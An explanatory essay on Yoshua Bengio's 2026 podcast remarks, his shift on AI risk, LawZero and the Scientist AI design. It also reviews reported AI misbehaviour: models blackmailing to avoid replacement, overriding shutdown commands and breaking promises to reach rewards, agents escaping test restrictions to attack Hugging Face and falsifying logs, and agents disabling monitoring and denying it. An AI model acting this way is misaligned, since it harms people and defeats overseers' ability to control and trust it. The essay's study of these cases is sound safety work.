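# Yoshua Bengio on the podcast Your Undivided Attention about agentic AI and Scientist AI

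## What did Bengio say on the podcast, and how did he come to think it?

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and a professor at the Université de Montréal. His research helped lay the foundations of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. In deep learning, large networks of simple computing units learn patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Since 2023 he has worked mainly on the dangers of AI.

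He put his case to a general audience in *The Race to Build God*, episode 127 of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast Your Undivided Attention, released on 19 February 2026. The Center is a nonprofit that campaigns on technology's effects on society. Most of the episode is a panel recorded in January at Human Change House, a venue that hosted a week of such talks in Davos during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting. Kenneth Cukier, deputy executive editor of The Economist, moderated. Bengio shared the stage with Tristan Harris, who once worked in the technology industry and now campaigns against its harms. Harris and a colleague, Daniel Barcay, introduce the recording. Harris says there that Bengio runs Mila, the Quebec AI institute. This is slightly inaccurate, since Bengio's newer nonprofit, LawZero, lists him as Mila's founder and scientific advisor and Valérie Pisano as Mila's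 chief executive.

### The argument about agency

Cukier first asked what AI is. In the Center for Humane Technology's transcript, Bengio replied that intelligence has two components: understanding the world, which is what science does, and acting on that understanding by planning and achieving goals. The second component is agency, the capacity to choose actions to achieve a goal. Systems can have more or less of it; a chatbot that answers one question has little, while a system that writes and runs software for hours with little human direction has a good deal. Systems with more agency are called agentic AI. Bengio said developers had put more and more of their effort into these systems over the past year.

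Bengio told Cukier that this would be great if two conditions held. The AI would have to do what people ask of it, which is the problem of alignment. (Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users want.) Somebody would also have to settle whose goals it serves. He thinks nobody has solved either problem yet.

Cukier asked how a technology could be smarter than people and yet "so dumb that it's going to want to kill us". Bengio traces unwanted goals to both of the stages in which companies train these systems. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of human writing. In the second, reinforcement learning, training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, such as a rater's approval or a completed task.

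Developers have to define what the system is rewarded for, and they cannot do it perfectly, so what they specify differs slightly from what they wanted. Bengio compared this with legislation. A law sets red lines, people and corporations find loopholes, and the drafting never ends because no text fully captures the moral aim behind it. The comparison is good up to a point. A corporation wants profit before anyone writes the law, whereas in reinforcement learning the training process itself searches for loopholes and strengthens the habit of using any that earn the reward.

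Bengio argued that in pretraining, a system that learns to imitate people picks up human drives along with human language, including the wish not to die. Cukier suggested cleaning the data by removing the internet's nastier forums and keeping only liturgy. Bengio disagreed, saying that deception runs all through human culture. He was also less worried about deception than about self-preservation, since nobody should want tools that resist being switched off. As evidence, he cited an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude threatened to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. He also pointed to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what pleases them instead of what is true, and to the harm it has done to vulnerable users.

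Bengio went further into this in April 2026, in an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice and runs a podcast. Wiblin was surprised that Bengio put so much weight on pretraining when companies were spending so heavily on giving models explicit goals. Bengio said both stages worried him. Reinforcement learning can produce instrumental goals, which are useful for achieving almost any other goal, and reward hacking, where a system collects the reward without doing the job. But neither explains why some models have disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from shutdown, which has no obvious benefit for the model. Protecting one's own kind is very human, so this behaviour may come from pretraining on human writing. All of this is called implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that training produced without its designers specifying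 it.

The argument shows how unwanted goals could arise, but not how strong they are or that developers will fail to train them out. Bengio acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that nobody, himself included, can guarantee that the companies' present methods will fail. But he considers "even a 1% chance" of something going very badly unacceptable. He is therefore defending the claim that adequate assurance of safety is missing, which is much easier to support than a forecast of disaster.

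His second condition, about who chooses the goals, still applies even if alignment succeeds completely. An obedient and very capable AI gives power to whoever commands it. Bengio said on the panel that this conflicts with the democratic principle of sharing power, and that democratic values could disappear in a world where one corporation, person or government holds most of the power.

### The remedy he offered

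Cukier asked whether AI needs a superego. Bengio said yes, and that he was working on one. He said that before any AI system delivers an output, something should check whether it would harm a person or society. Humans cannot check every exchange, so the check has to be automatic, and people must be able to fully trust the AI that does it, which means it cannot be a system that tries to please anybody or preserve itself. Bengio said he was now convinced that an AI can be built that gives honest answers regardless of their consequences. People could then ask it whether another system's output is dangerous, and withhold the output if it is.

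This goes back to his opening distinction. The checking system keeps the understanding and leaves out the acting, and he calls it Scientist AI.

When Cukier said, "So you solved it," Bengio replied that he had not. He said he had the theory, but building the system might take years and a lot of capital. He also wanted more companies to work on alignment, but thought their incentives discouraged it.

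### Incentives, and the claims that were Harris's

Many of the episode's most memorable claims came from Harris. He said that insiders at AI companies believe they are building a god, that chatbot makers compete for users' emotional attachment, and that Meta had let its chatbots use sensual language with eight-year-olds. He also said that AI safety organisations had received about $150 million in the previous year, as much as the companies spend in a day.

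The Center for Humane Technology corrects some of this on the episode page. It says that the documented tests of Meta's chatbots involved researchers posing as 13-year-olds, not eight-year-olds, and that the $150 million figure is "not strictly verifiable". Harris accused Grok of sexualising conversations with children, but the reporting the Center cites concerned sexualised images involving minors. There was also no Google House at Davos in 2026. The Center maintains that the fundamental concern stands, and none of the corrections applies to anything Bengio said.

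Bengio agreed that the companies are in a race but was gentler about the people running them. He said many of them understand the danger but feel they have no choice, because a firm that doesn't compete as hard as it can might disappear. They also think they can do more for safety if their company is in the lead. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best move leaves all of them worse off than restraint would, and only an outside power can change the incentives.

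When Cukier told him to "fly the plane lower", meaning to be more concrete, Bengio named public opinion as the most important outside factor. It affects companies directly, since they do not want to look bad, and it pushes governments to regulate and to work with one another. He also mentioned liability insurance without saying how it would work; presumably an insurer that had to pay for the damage would charge careless developers more. Because the leading companies are in rival countries, he thought those countries would have to agree on rules. These proposals are still not very concrete. They also conflict with the Center's own blurb for the episode, since Bengio asked for ways to "nudge" companies towards better incentives and the Center wrote that there may be no way to do that, or to regulate them into it.

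He was more specific in April, when he described the simplest treaty he could imagine. It would bind its members to develop advanced AI safely, never use it to dominate other countries, and share the benefits.

### How he changed his mind

In March 2019 Bengio was already worried about how people might use AI. The New York Times' *He Helped Create A.I. Now, He Worries About ‘Killer Robots.’* (2019) reported that he supported regulating AI and banning lethal autonomous weapons by treaty. He called the idea of a machine turning on its creator "ridiculous". He said that machines have no egos, and that we imagine a revolt "because we are projecting our psychology into the machines".

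In 2019, Bengio thought people were projecting human psychology onto machines. By the time he spoke at Davos in 2026, he believed that training machines on human text gives them a version of it.

Bengio's own explanation of the change is mostly about timing. He told Wiblin that the main reason he dismissed such fears was that he was "hiding behind the belief" that dangerous AI was far off and that the benefits would arrive well before it. He also said the Terminator story was ridiculous because of the time travel. The Times records neither point, only the one about egos. Both accounts can be true. But the 2019 argument was a serious one, and the claim about imitation answers it, if it is right, while a shorter timeline does not.

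Bengio had known of the case for worry for more than a decade. He had read the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book on the subject in 2019, and his student David Krueger kept raising it. "You want to feel good about your work," he told Wiblin, adding that money was not the reason.

Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio told TIME that his reaction was "visceral", and he needed the winter and much of the spring to adjust. In August 2023 he wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore the harmful uses of his science, and that he had paid too little attention to losing control of superhuman AI. In the same post he denied ever saying that he felt "lost" over his life's work, as a BBC headline had claimed. By his account, the thought of his children finally changed his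 mind. He cited a Buddhist idea that reason alone is too weak to defeat an emotion that leads a person astray, and that only another emotion can.

Wiblin was uneasy with this kind of explanation, because people who dismiss the risk also say that those who fear it have read too much science fiction, and explaining away each other's views persuades nobody. Bengio agreed that the arguments have to be answered one by one. He said he had looked for someone who could reassure him but had not found the answers convincing. He did not mention that, if researchers tend to believe whatever lets them feel good about their work, this also applies to his present confidence, which rests on his own research.

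### Do the positions fit together?

That confidence has grown. In January 2026, days before Davos, he told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier and that his optimism had since risen "by a big margin". In April he credited this to about eight months of mathematical work. But in September he warned in AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that humanity is losing control of AI, after OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face. In October Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, told safety-minded staff to leave, but also wrote that he had "never been more confident" of a path to AI under human control.

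Bengio's hope and alarm are mostly compatible because they concern different things. He is hopeful that a safe design exists, but alarmed by the systems companies are building now, which use a different design.

One statement from April fits less well. Bengio said a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship was "probably even more likely" than loss of control, because he now saw a way to avoid losing control, at least when nobody intends it. His design would reduce that risk only if AI developers adopted it, so the ranking seems to assume they will. He gave little reason to expect this. In the same interview, he said the leading companies did not really understand his proposal and were putting all their attention into small changes to their current recipe.

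His approach has changed too. At Davos he put public opinion first, partly because it would move governments. By October he no longer expected enough regulation in time, even with the companies asking for it, so he turned to their employees. He conceded that they have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources. But he judged that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. The obvious worry is that if cautious people leave, less cautious ones will make the decisions. He also used the letter to recruit for LawZero, writing that what it lacks is time "and people like you".

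### LawZero

Bengio launched LawZero in Montréal on 3 June 2025 with more than 15 researchers, after an incubation at Mila. Its purpose, according to its launch statement (LawZero, 2025), is to conduct research and develop technical solutions for AI that is safe by design. The statement cites evidence that leading models were developing deception, self-preservation and misaligned goals. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compared AI development to driving up an unfamiliar mountain road in thick fog, without guardrails, with his children and grandchild in the car.

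Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) put LawZero's initial funding at $30 million, from backers including one of Eric Schmidt's philanthropies and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. A grant from the Gates Foundation took the total past US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In February 2026, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) listed LawZero's work as a potential area of cooperation between the two countries but did not specify an amount of funding.

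The sum came on 16 September, and news reports gave it as CAN$300 million (about US$216 million) from Canada and Germany. LawZero's official release (2026) describes a commitment of "up to" that amount, so the figure is a maximum. It is about six times everything LawZero had raised from donors. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reported that the money will pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada, through a partnership with the data-centre firms Hypertec and 5C.

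Government money on this scale is in tension with one of LawZero's founding aims. The organization chose to be a nonprofit to insulate itself from both market and government pressure. It also describes AI as a global public good, whereas Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, welcomed the funding as a way to strengthen "sovereign AI capacity" and to build AI "on Canadian terms". LawZero named its board in January, with Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, as chair and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among the members. Bengio, who had anticipated this sort of problem, told Goldman then that the directors would have to help decide whom to work with, how to share the results, and how to keep the technology from becoming "a tool of domination".

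## How good is the evidence that AI systems deceive people and resist shutdown?

Bengio's main evidence on the panel was an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*. The researchers invented a company and gave an AI model a job there, with a mission, access to the company's email and the ability to send messages. One email they planted said that a new system would soon replace the model, and another revealed that the person in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In many runs the model threatened to expose the affair unless that person cancelled the replacement.

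The researchers varied whether the model faced replacement and whether the company's plans conflicted with the goal it had given the model. Either condition alone was enough to produce blackmail in some models. Since some did it without facing replacement, Bengio's explanation at Davos, that the model blackmailed because it didn't want to be shut down, is too simple.

In the Center for Humane Technology's transcript, Harris then says that Anthropic went on to test the other companies' models and that all of them blackmailed between 79% and 96% of the time. That range is correct for five models that faced both replacement and a conflict of goals. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. But Anthropic tested 16 models, and some blackmailed far less often. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the scenario, and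 in a version adapted for them they blackmailed in 9% and 1% of runs, respectively.

These models are now old. According to Anthropic's post *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026), no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) has blackmailed anyone in this test. Some of these results are weaker evidence of good behaviour than others. The post's technical version, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), discloses that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios built like the test itself. In the paper's experiments, this kind of training lowered the blackmail score without improving behaviour on broader audits. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successor Opus 4.5.

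Later Claude models never had that training, so their scores of zero are better evidence. But their training data may include accounts of the experiment, because it has been widely discussed online since June 2025. Kutasov and colleagues ran their own experiments on older models to avoid this problem.

### Was the model playing a part?

The best-known criticism is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It compares research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those attempts seemed successful until the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

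Summerfield and colleagues suspect something similar here. Researchers write a story in which the model has a goal, leave an unethical route to it, and count how often the model takes that route. Anthropic's supplementary material acknowledged that the blackmail story closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The result therefore shows that a model can blackmail, but it is weak evidence of how often one would do so in ordinary work. An Anthropic researcher, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point of the experiment was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people".

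Summerfield and colleagues are just as doubtful about shutdown experiments. In one, researchers gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through to shut themselves down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the models had conflicting instructions. A model told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better might waver in the same way, and nobody would be alarmed. This is a good objection to many of the runs, but it doesn't explain why some models overwrote the command even when explicitly told not to.

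Summerfield and colleagues do not dismiss the risk. They want better controls because they take it seriously.

One reply to the role-play objection is that an agent playing a villain can still do real harm. If it has a real email account, it sends a real threat. As The Next Web (2026) put it, "The cost is the same." Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor, whose crimes on stage tell us nothing about how he behaves at home. That comparison would be more reassuring if an AI agent could reliably tell role-play from reality.

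In Anthropic's experiment, Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This is some evidence that the model wasn't playing a role for the researchers, since a model doing that would be expected to blackmail more often when it wrote that it was being tested. The result also makes good test scores harder to trust, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

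### Did the model learn this from human writing?

Of Bengio's two causes, imitation and reward, Anthropic's evidence on the blackmail points to imitation.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have rewarded it by accident, or it might have spread from training on other tasks. The safety training might also have had a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour this third explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, whereas the blackmail test gave the model tools and let it act.

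Three findings support them. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though training had attached good conduct to that one character. Reinforcement learning improved behaviour in these tests, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reward causes the misbehaviour. When they trained a model on invented stories about AIs that act well, none of them about blackmail, its misbehaviour fell significantly. A larger set, combining such stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

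This is good evidence that imitation matters, but it doesn't quite support Bengio's version, in which models absorb the human wish to survive. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs do in science fiction. This kind of role-play is close to what the British critics suspected, and it doesn't require the model to have a drive to survive that persists across situations.

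The remedy depends on which version is right. Developers can outweigh bad stories about robots with better ones, but the human wish to survive appears in nearly everything people write. The experiment cannot fully separate the two versions. It shows that new stories change the behaviour, but not that old stories caused it.

### Does reward training produce goals nobody chose?

The case against reward is harder to test, because a model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever earns reward behave the same as long as the right behaviour earns the reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, found a way to distinguish the two by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its work in training.

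They took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards some feature of the work, call it *f*, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped the two. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and calculated:

gap = (how often *f* appears when the grader wants it and leadership doesn't) − (how often *f* appears when leadership wants it and the grader doesn't)

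A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The features were mostly trivial, such as single or double quotation marks in code, so that the model had no other reason to choose one over another.

Telling the model what the grader rewards would have been easier, but models recognize this as a test. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes a case where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and sided with the user.

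The team applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. The gap between two other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the job without it. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version also broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents.

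The researchers also checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the user or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

I think this is the strongest experimental support for Bengio's argument about reward. The researchers acknowledge that their claims hold only for the tasks they tested, and that they used versions of o3 that OpenAI never released. The result also isn't evidence of self-preservation, because the study doesn't distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that pursues it to avoid being modified.

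### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The earlier evidence involved invented companies, but in July 2026 AI agents attacked a real one, Hugging Face, during tests run by OpenAI. OpenAI was testing several models on hacking exercises, each of which asked an agent to break into a practice program in a specified way and retrieve a code. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and set up a shared message board.

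Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Most of them came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

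The agents attacked mainly to learn about an automated scorer. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in this. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed. They had already found a way to cheat and get the code, but believed the scorer would check how they got it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the scorer never made that check, so breaking into the company did not raise the agents' scores. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced it. This looks much like what Højmark and colleagues measured in the laboratory.

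The evidence of deception is more mixed. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but nearly all carried on. A few refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. Agents put much effort into falsifying the records of their own actions, but they did this to fool the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contain falsified entries, all of them small trials. Wijk and colleagues found frequent attempts to get past automated security checks but only rare, weak signs of wanting to deceive people. The clearest cases were harmless-sounding labels on malicious files.

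There is even less sign of self-preservation. Some agents volunteered for experiments likely to wreck their own run, because the results would help the others. One stalled, another agent pressured it, and it apparently went ahead. This would be odd behavior for a system with a strong survival drive, although a model continues to exist after a run ends, and many of these agents thought they had already lost their chance of passing.

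In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published on 11 September, Bengio attributed such incidents to the same two causes he had named at Davos. He added that he uses "seek" and "try" as shorthand, as when we say that a plant seeks sunlight, without implying anything about consciousness. He argues that agents trained to earn rewards will cooperate whenever their goals overlap. This explains why agents searched together for a way to fool the scorer, but it explains the volunteers less well, since an agent interested only in its own reward has no reason to sacrifice its chances. OpenAI suspects that the unauthorised communication resulted from training in which agents work as a team.

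It is unclear how far the incident generalises, but it is a poor guide to everyday use. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers' agents normally have, and 93% of the exercises discussed on the board came from a set that its models had never solved. In a later test, the instructions and software used in ChatGPT cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But nobody scripted the break-in, so the critics' main complaint about the blackmail experiment doesn't apply to it.

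The investigation had weaknesses too. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and about 5% of the agents ran on that same model. The investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

Other cases are less dramatic. In May, METR published a report on agents working inside four leading AI companies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes covering their tracks. The count shows that this happens, but we can't tell how often without knowing how many tasks the agents completed.

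In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring during two coding tasks and that one then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which the agents took routine instructions as permission and pushed on, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Over-persistence could well account for the disabled alerts, since an agent may remove whatever is in its way, even if it is a safeguard. The false denial needs further explanation, which might be an ordinary error about the agent's own actions or something worse.

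### Flattery, and the lawsuits

Sycophancy is the form of misalignment most people have encountered. Bengio says it arises because companies train chatbots on human approval, and people often prefer agreeable answers to true ones.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested the effects of sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Science, 2026). They asked 11 leading models for personal advice and compared the replies with those of people. The models endorsed what the user had done about 50% more often than humans did. They also sided with the writer in about half of the online forum posts where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong.

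They then ran preregistered experiments with more than 2,400 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot were afterwards more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more inclined to use it again. This supports Bengio's explanation, because a chatbot trained on such preferences would learn to flatter. The experiments measured attitudes after short conversations, not the effects of months of flattery. Flattery also doesn't require a plan to deceive, so Bengio's remark at Davos that chatbots are "lying to make you feel good" goes further than this evidence.

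On the panel, Harris raised the deaths of two teenagers, Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer. His organisation has worked on both cases, so he spoke as an advocate. Both boys had talked at length with chatbots, and their families alleged in court that the chatbots caused their deaths. Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company denied responsibility that November. Setzer's mother sued Character.AI and Google in 2024. They agreed to settle in January 2026, so her claims never reached a verdict.

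## How is Scientist AI supposed to work?

In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) compared today's training methods to training an actor, who imitates or pleases people. He wanted to train something closer to a psychologist, who tries to understand why people say what they say and doesn't need to imitate or please them.

### The 2025 proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) contains the first full design of Scientist AI. The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to the better supported ones. An inference machine then uses these theories to answer questions with probabilities.

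The game of Go shows why Scientist AI separates the world model from the inference machine. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing it well takes a large neural network. Similarly, a theory of how the world works may be short even if answering questions with it takes a lot of computation. A program that knows the rules of Go can train on games it generates itself, and the inference machine would likewise train on examples that the world model generates.

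Suppose a university laboratory publishes a paper reporting that a compound damages the liver, and the manufacturer publishes one reporting that it does not. An ordinary language model learns from these papers how each kind of author writes. Scientist AI should instead estimate how likely it is that the compound damages the liver, given that both papers exist.

Bengio and colleagues wanted this system to be intelligent without being an agent. They describe agency as resting on three pillars, each a matter of degree:

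- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has almost none.
- Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing.
- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

A system can have a preference without looking like an agent. If designers train a toxicity classifier to treat a missed poison as twice as bad as a false alarm, they give it a small preference, even though it only outputs a number. Scientist AI therefore applies caution in a separate check, not in the part that estimates probabilities.

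Bengio and colleagues think an AI needs all three pillars to be dangerous in the way they fear, so removing one should be enough. They want to keep intelligence and limit both of the others, in case one safeguard fails. To limit affordances, they allow the system only to report probabilities. They train it towards a single correct probability for each question, so it has no room to choose an answer for its effects. To limit goal-directedness, they don't reward it for real-world results during training. The system also starts afresh with every question, so it has no memory in which to keep a plan.

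Limiting Scientist AI's affordances is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because people act on what they read, and a probability it reports can affect a market or an election. Its safety therefore depends mostly on its having no goals.

### Contextualization

The design has changed since then. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) describes a version that no longer has a separate world model. In this version, one model, the Predictor, estimates probabilities, and another, the Explainer, suggests what the Predictor should consider. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's non-technical overview, uses the older names "estimator" and "generator". It describes the estimator's picture of cause and effect as implicit until the generator draws parts of it out.

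The first step, contextualization, rewrites each claim in the training data as a record that a source made the claim. The record is true even if the claim is false. "C damages the liver" becomes "A paper from this laboratory, published in this journal in 2019, claimed that C damages the liver." The manufacturer's paper, which contradicts this one, is rewritten in the same way. The system can accept both records because they are consistent with each other.

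Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act. They reserve factual wording for direct measurements, the results of computations, proven statements and hypotheses. So "C damages the liver" can still appear in factual wording, but as a hypothesis whose probability the system has to estimate. In doubtful cases, they default to recording a communication act. Bengio (2025) still called the process "truthification" in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, where he treated even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts. The laboratory's own instrument readings could count as measurements.

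This should make the system much harder to sway by repetition. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. Ordinary training would make a model more likely to repeat the claim, whereas training on the contextualized records would mainly teach the system about the people who make it. If C's manufacturer posted its denial on a thousand websites, the system should mostly learn that the manufacturer often repeats the denial.

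The two kinds of wording also let users ask whether C damages the liver, instead of asking for an imitation of what a toxicologist would say about it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that ordinary language models can answer only the second kind of question. The July paper sets out what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.

### The Predictor

The Predictor takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns Q(*y* | *x*), its estimate of the probability that *y* is true given *x*. Training pushes this estimate towards the Bayesian posterior. The posterior weights each hypothesis by how plausible it was beforehand (the prior) and how likely it made the observed data.

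Some invented numbers show how this works for C. Suppose 10% of similar compounds damage the liver. Laboratories like this one report damage for 80% of the harmful compounds they test and, by mistake, for 10% of the harmless ones. Manufacturers report no damage for 95% of harmless compounds, but also for 60% of harmful ones. If the two papers' errors are independent, the calculation is:

C is harmful: 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.048

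C is harmless: 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.0855

Probability that C is harmful: 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.0855) ≈ 36%

The laboratory's paper alone would raise the probability from 10% to 47%. The manufacturer's denial lowers it only to 36%, because manufacturers in this example usually deny damage whether or not it exists, so the records need to include who made each statement.

In the real system, the Predictor would have to learn from the data how far to trust each kind of source, because nobody would supply these percentages. It would also average over many theories of how the data arose, with a prior that favours simple ones. In the 2025 version, each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior weight, so a theory that is ten bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight.

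Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because it depends only on the prior and the data, not on what anyone would like to hear. It can still be wrong, and bringing it closer to the truth takes more or better data, since more computing power only brings the Predictor closer to the posterior.

Nobody can calculate the full posterior exactly, because that would require adding up every possible theory. The 2025 paper suggests scoring each theory separately by multiplying its prior by how well it fits the data, and training a network to produce theories in proportion to their scores. The 2026 paper requires, more generally, that the measure of error that training reduces reach zero only when the Predictor matches the posterior on every question.

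Fornasiere and colleagues explain that when two theories fit the evidence equally well, the Predictor averages them and has no drive to find out which is right. It would report 36% for C and stop, whereas a human toxicologist would probably want to run another test.

### The Explainer

The Predictor can answer immediately or first consider statements that the Explainer proposes. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking.

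For C, the Explainer might propose the statement "The manufacturer's doses were too low to show damage." Suppose this is true of half of all manufacturers' studies and accounts for many of the harmful compounds they miss. Given both papers, the Predictor should give this statement a probability of about 60%. The probability of damage is 47% if the statement is true, because the manufacturer's paper then provides no evidence about C, and 19% if it is false. The weighted average is 0.6 × 47% + 0.4 × 19%, or about 36% again.

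A perfect Bayesian calculation would give the same answer with or without this step, but a neural network is imperfect and may do better on several easier questions than on one hard one. The step also produces a list of reasons that people can inspect.

Whenever a source has asserted X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. To explain the laboratory's claim, it must therefore propose "C damages the liver", perhaps alongside "The laboratory contaminated its samples." The Predictor must give each explanation a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities according to how well the explanations account for the records.

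Bengio and colleagues need this rule because factual wording is rare in the data outside mathematics and the sciences. Almost all the data on history or psychology will be claims. Without training in judging whether such claims are true, the system might instead predict what people would say.

The Explainer doesn't have to be neutral. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that it may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the Predictor judges those arguments. They compare this to a court weighing the charges that police bring. But a court can be misled by what the police leave out, so the Explainer still has to find the considerations that matter.

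### Consequence invariance

Contextualization is meant to stop the Predictor from picking up goals by imitation, and consequence invariance is meant to stop it from doing so through reward. Under consequence invariance, training may use the prior and a fixed dataset, but it may not reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause in the world or what anyone expects them to cause.

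Suppose the Predictor's estimate for C leads to angry letters from the manufacturer. Training it to attract fewer letters would break the rule. Rewarding it for forecasts that come true after release would also break the rule, though less obviously. If the Predictor forecasts that regulators will probably withdraw C, they may withdraw it because of the forecast. Training would then reward the Predictor for making the world fit its forecasts.

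For the same reason, developers are not allowed to choose between saved versions of the Predictor based on how each one's forecasts turned out after release. They can add the outcomes to a later dataset, as ordinary records, and use it for a new training run.

The Predictor may still predict the consequences of its own answers, and the Guardrail depends on these predictions. To allow this, Bengio and colleagues use a method from the mathematics of cause and effect, treating a published answer as an action imposed from outside rather than as evidence about what was already true. Publishing "C is probably harmful" can change the Predictor's forecast of C's sales, but it must not change its estimate of whether C damages the liver.

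Some questions have more than one answer that would prove right if published. Regulators might stay calm if the system publishes a 20% chance of withdrawal, which would make 20% about right, but become alarmed if it publishes 80%, which would make 80% about right. The scaffold, not the Predictor, chooses between these answers. It is the ordinary code that sends questions to the Predictor and decides what to do with its answers, and it has to use explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm.

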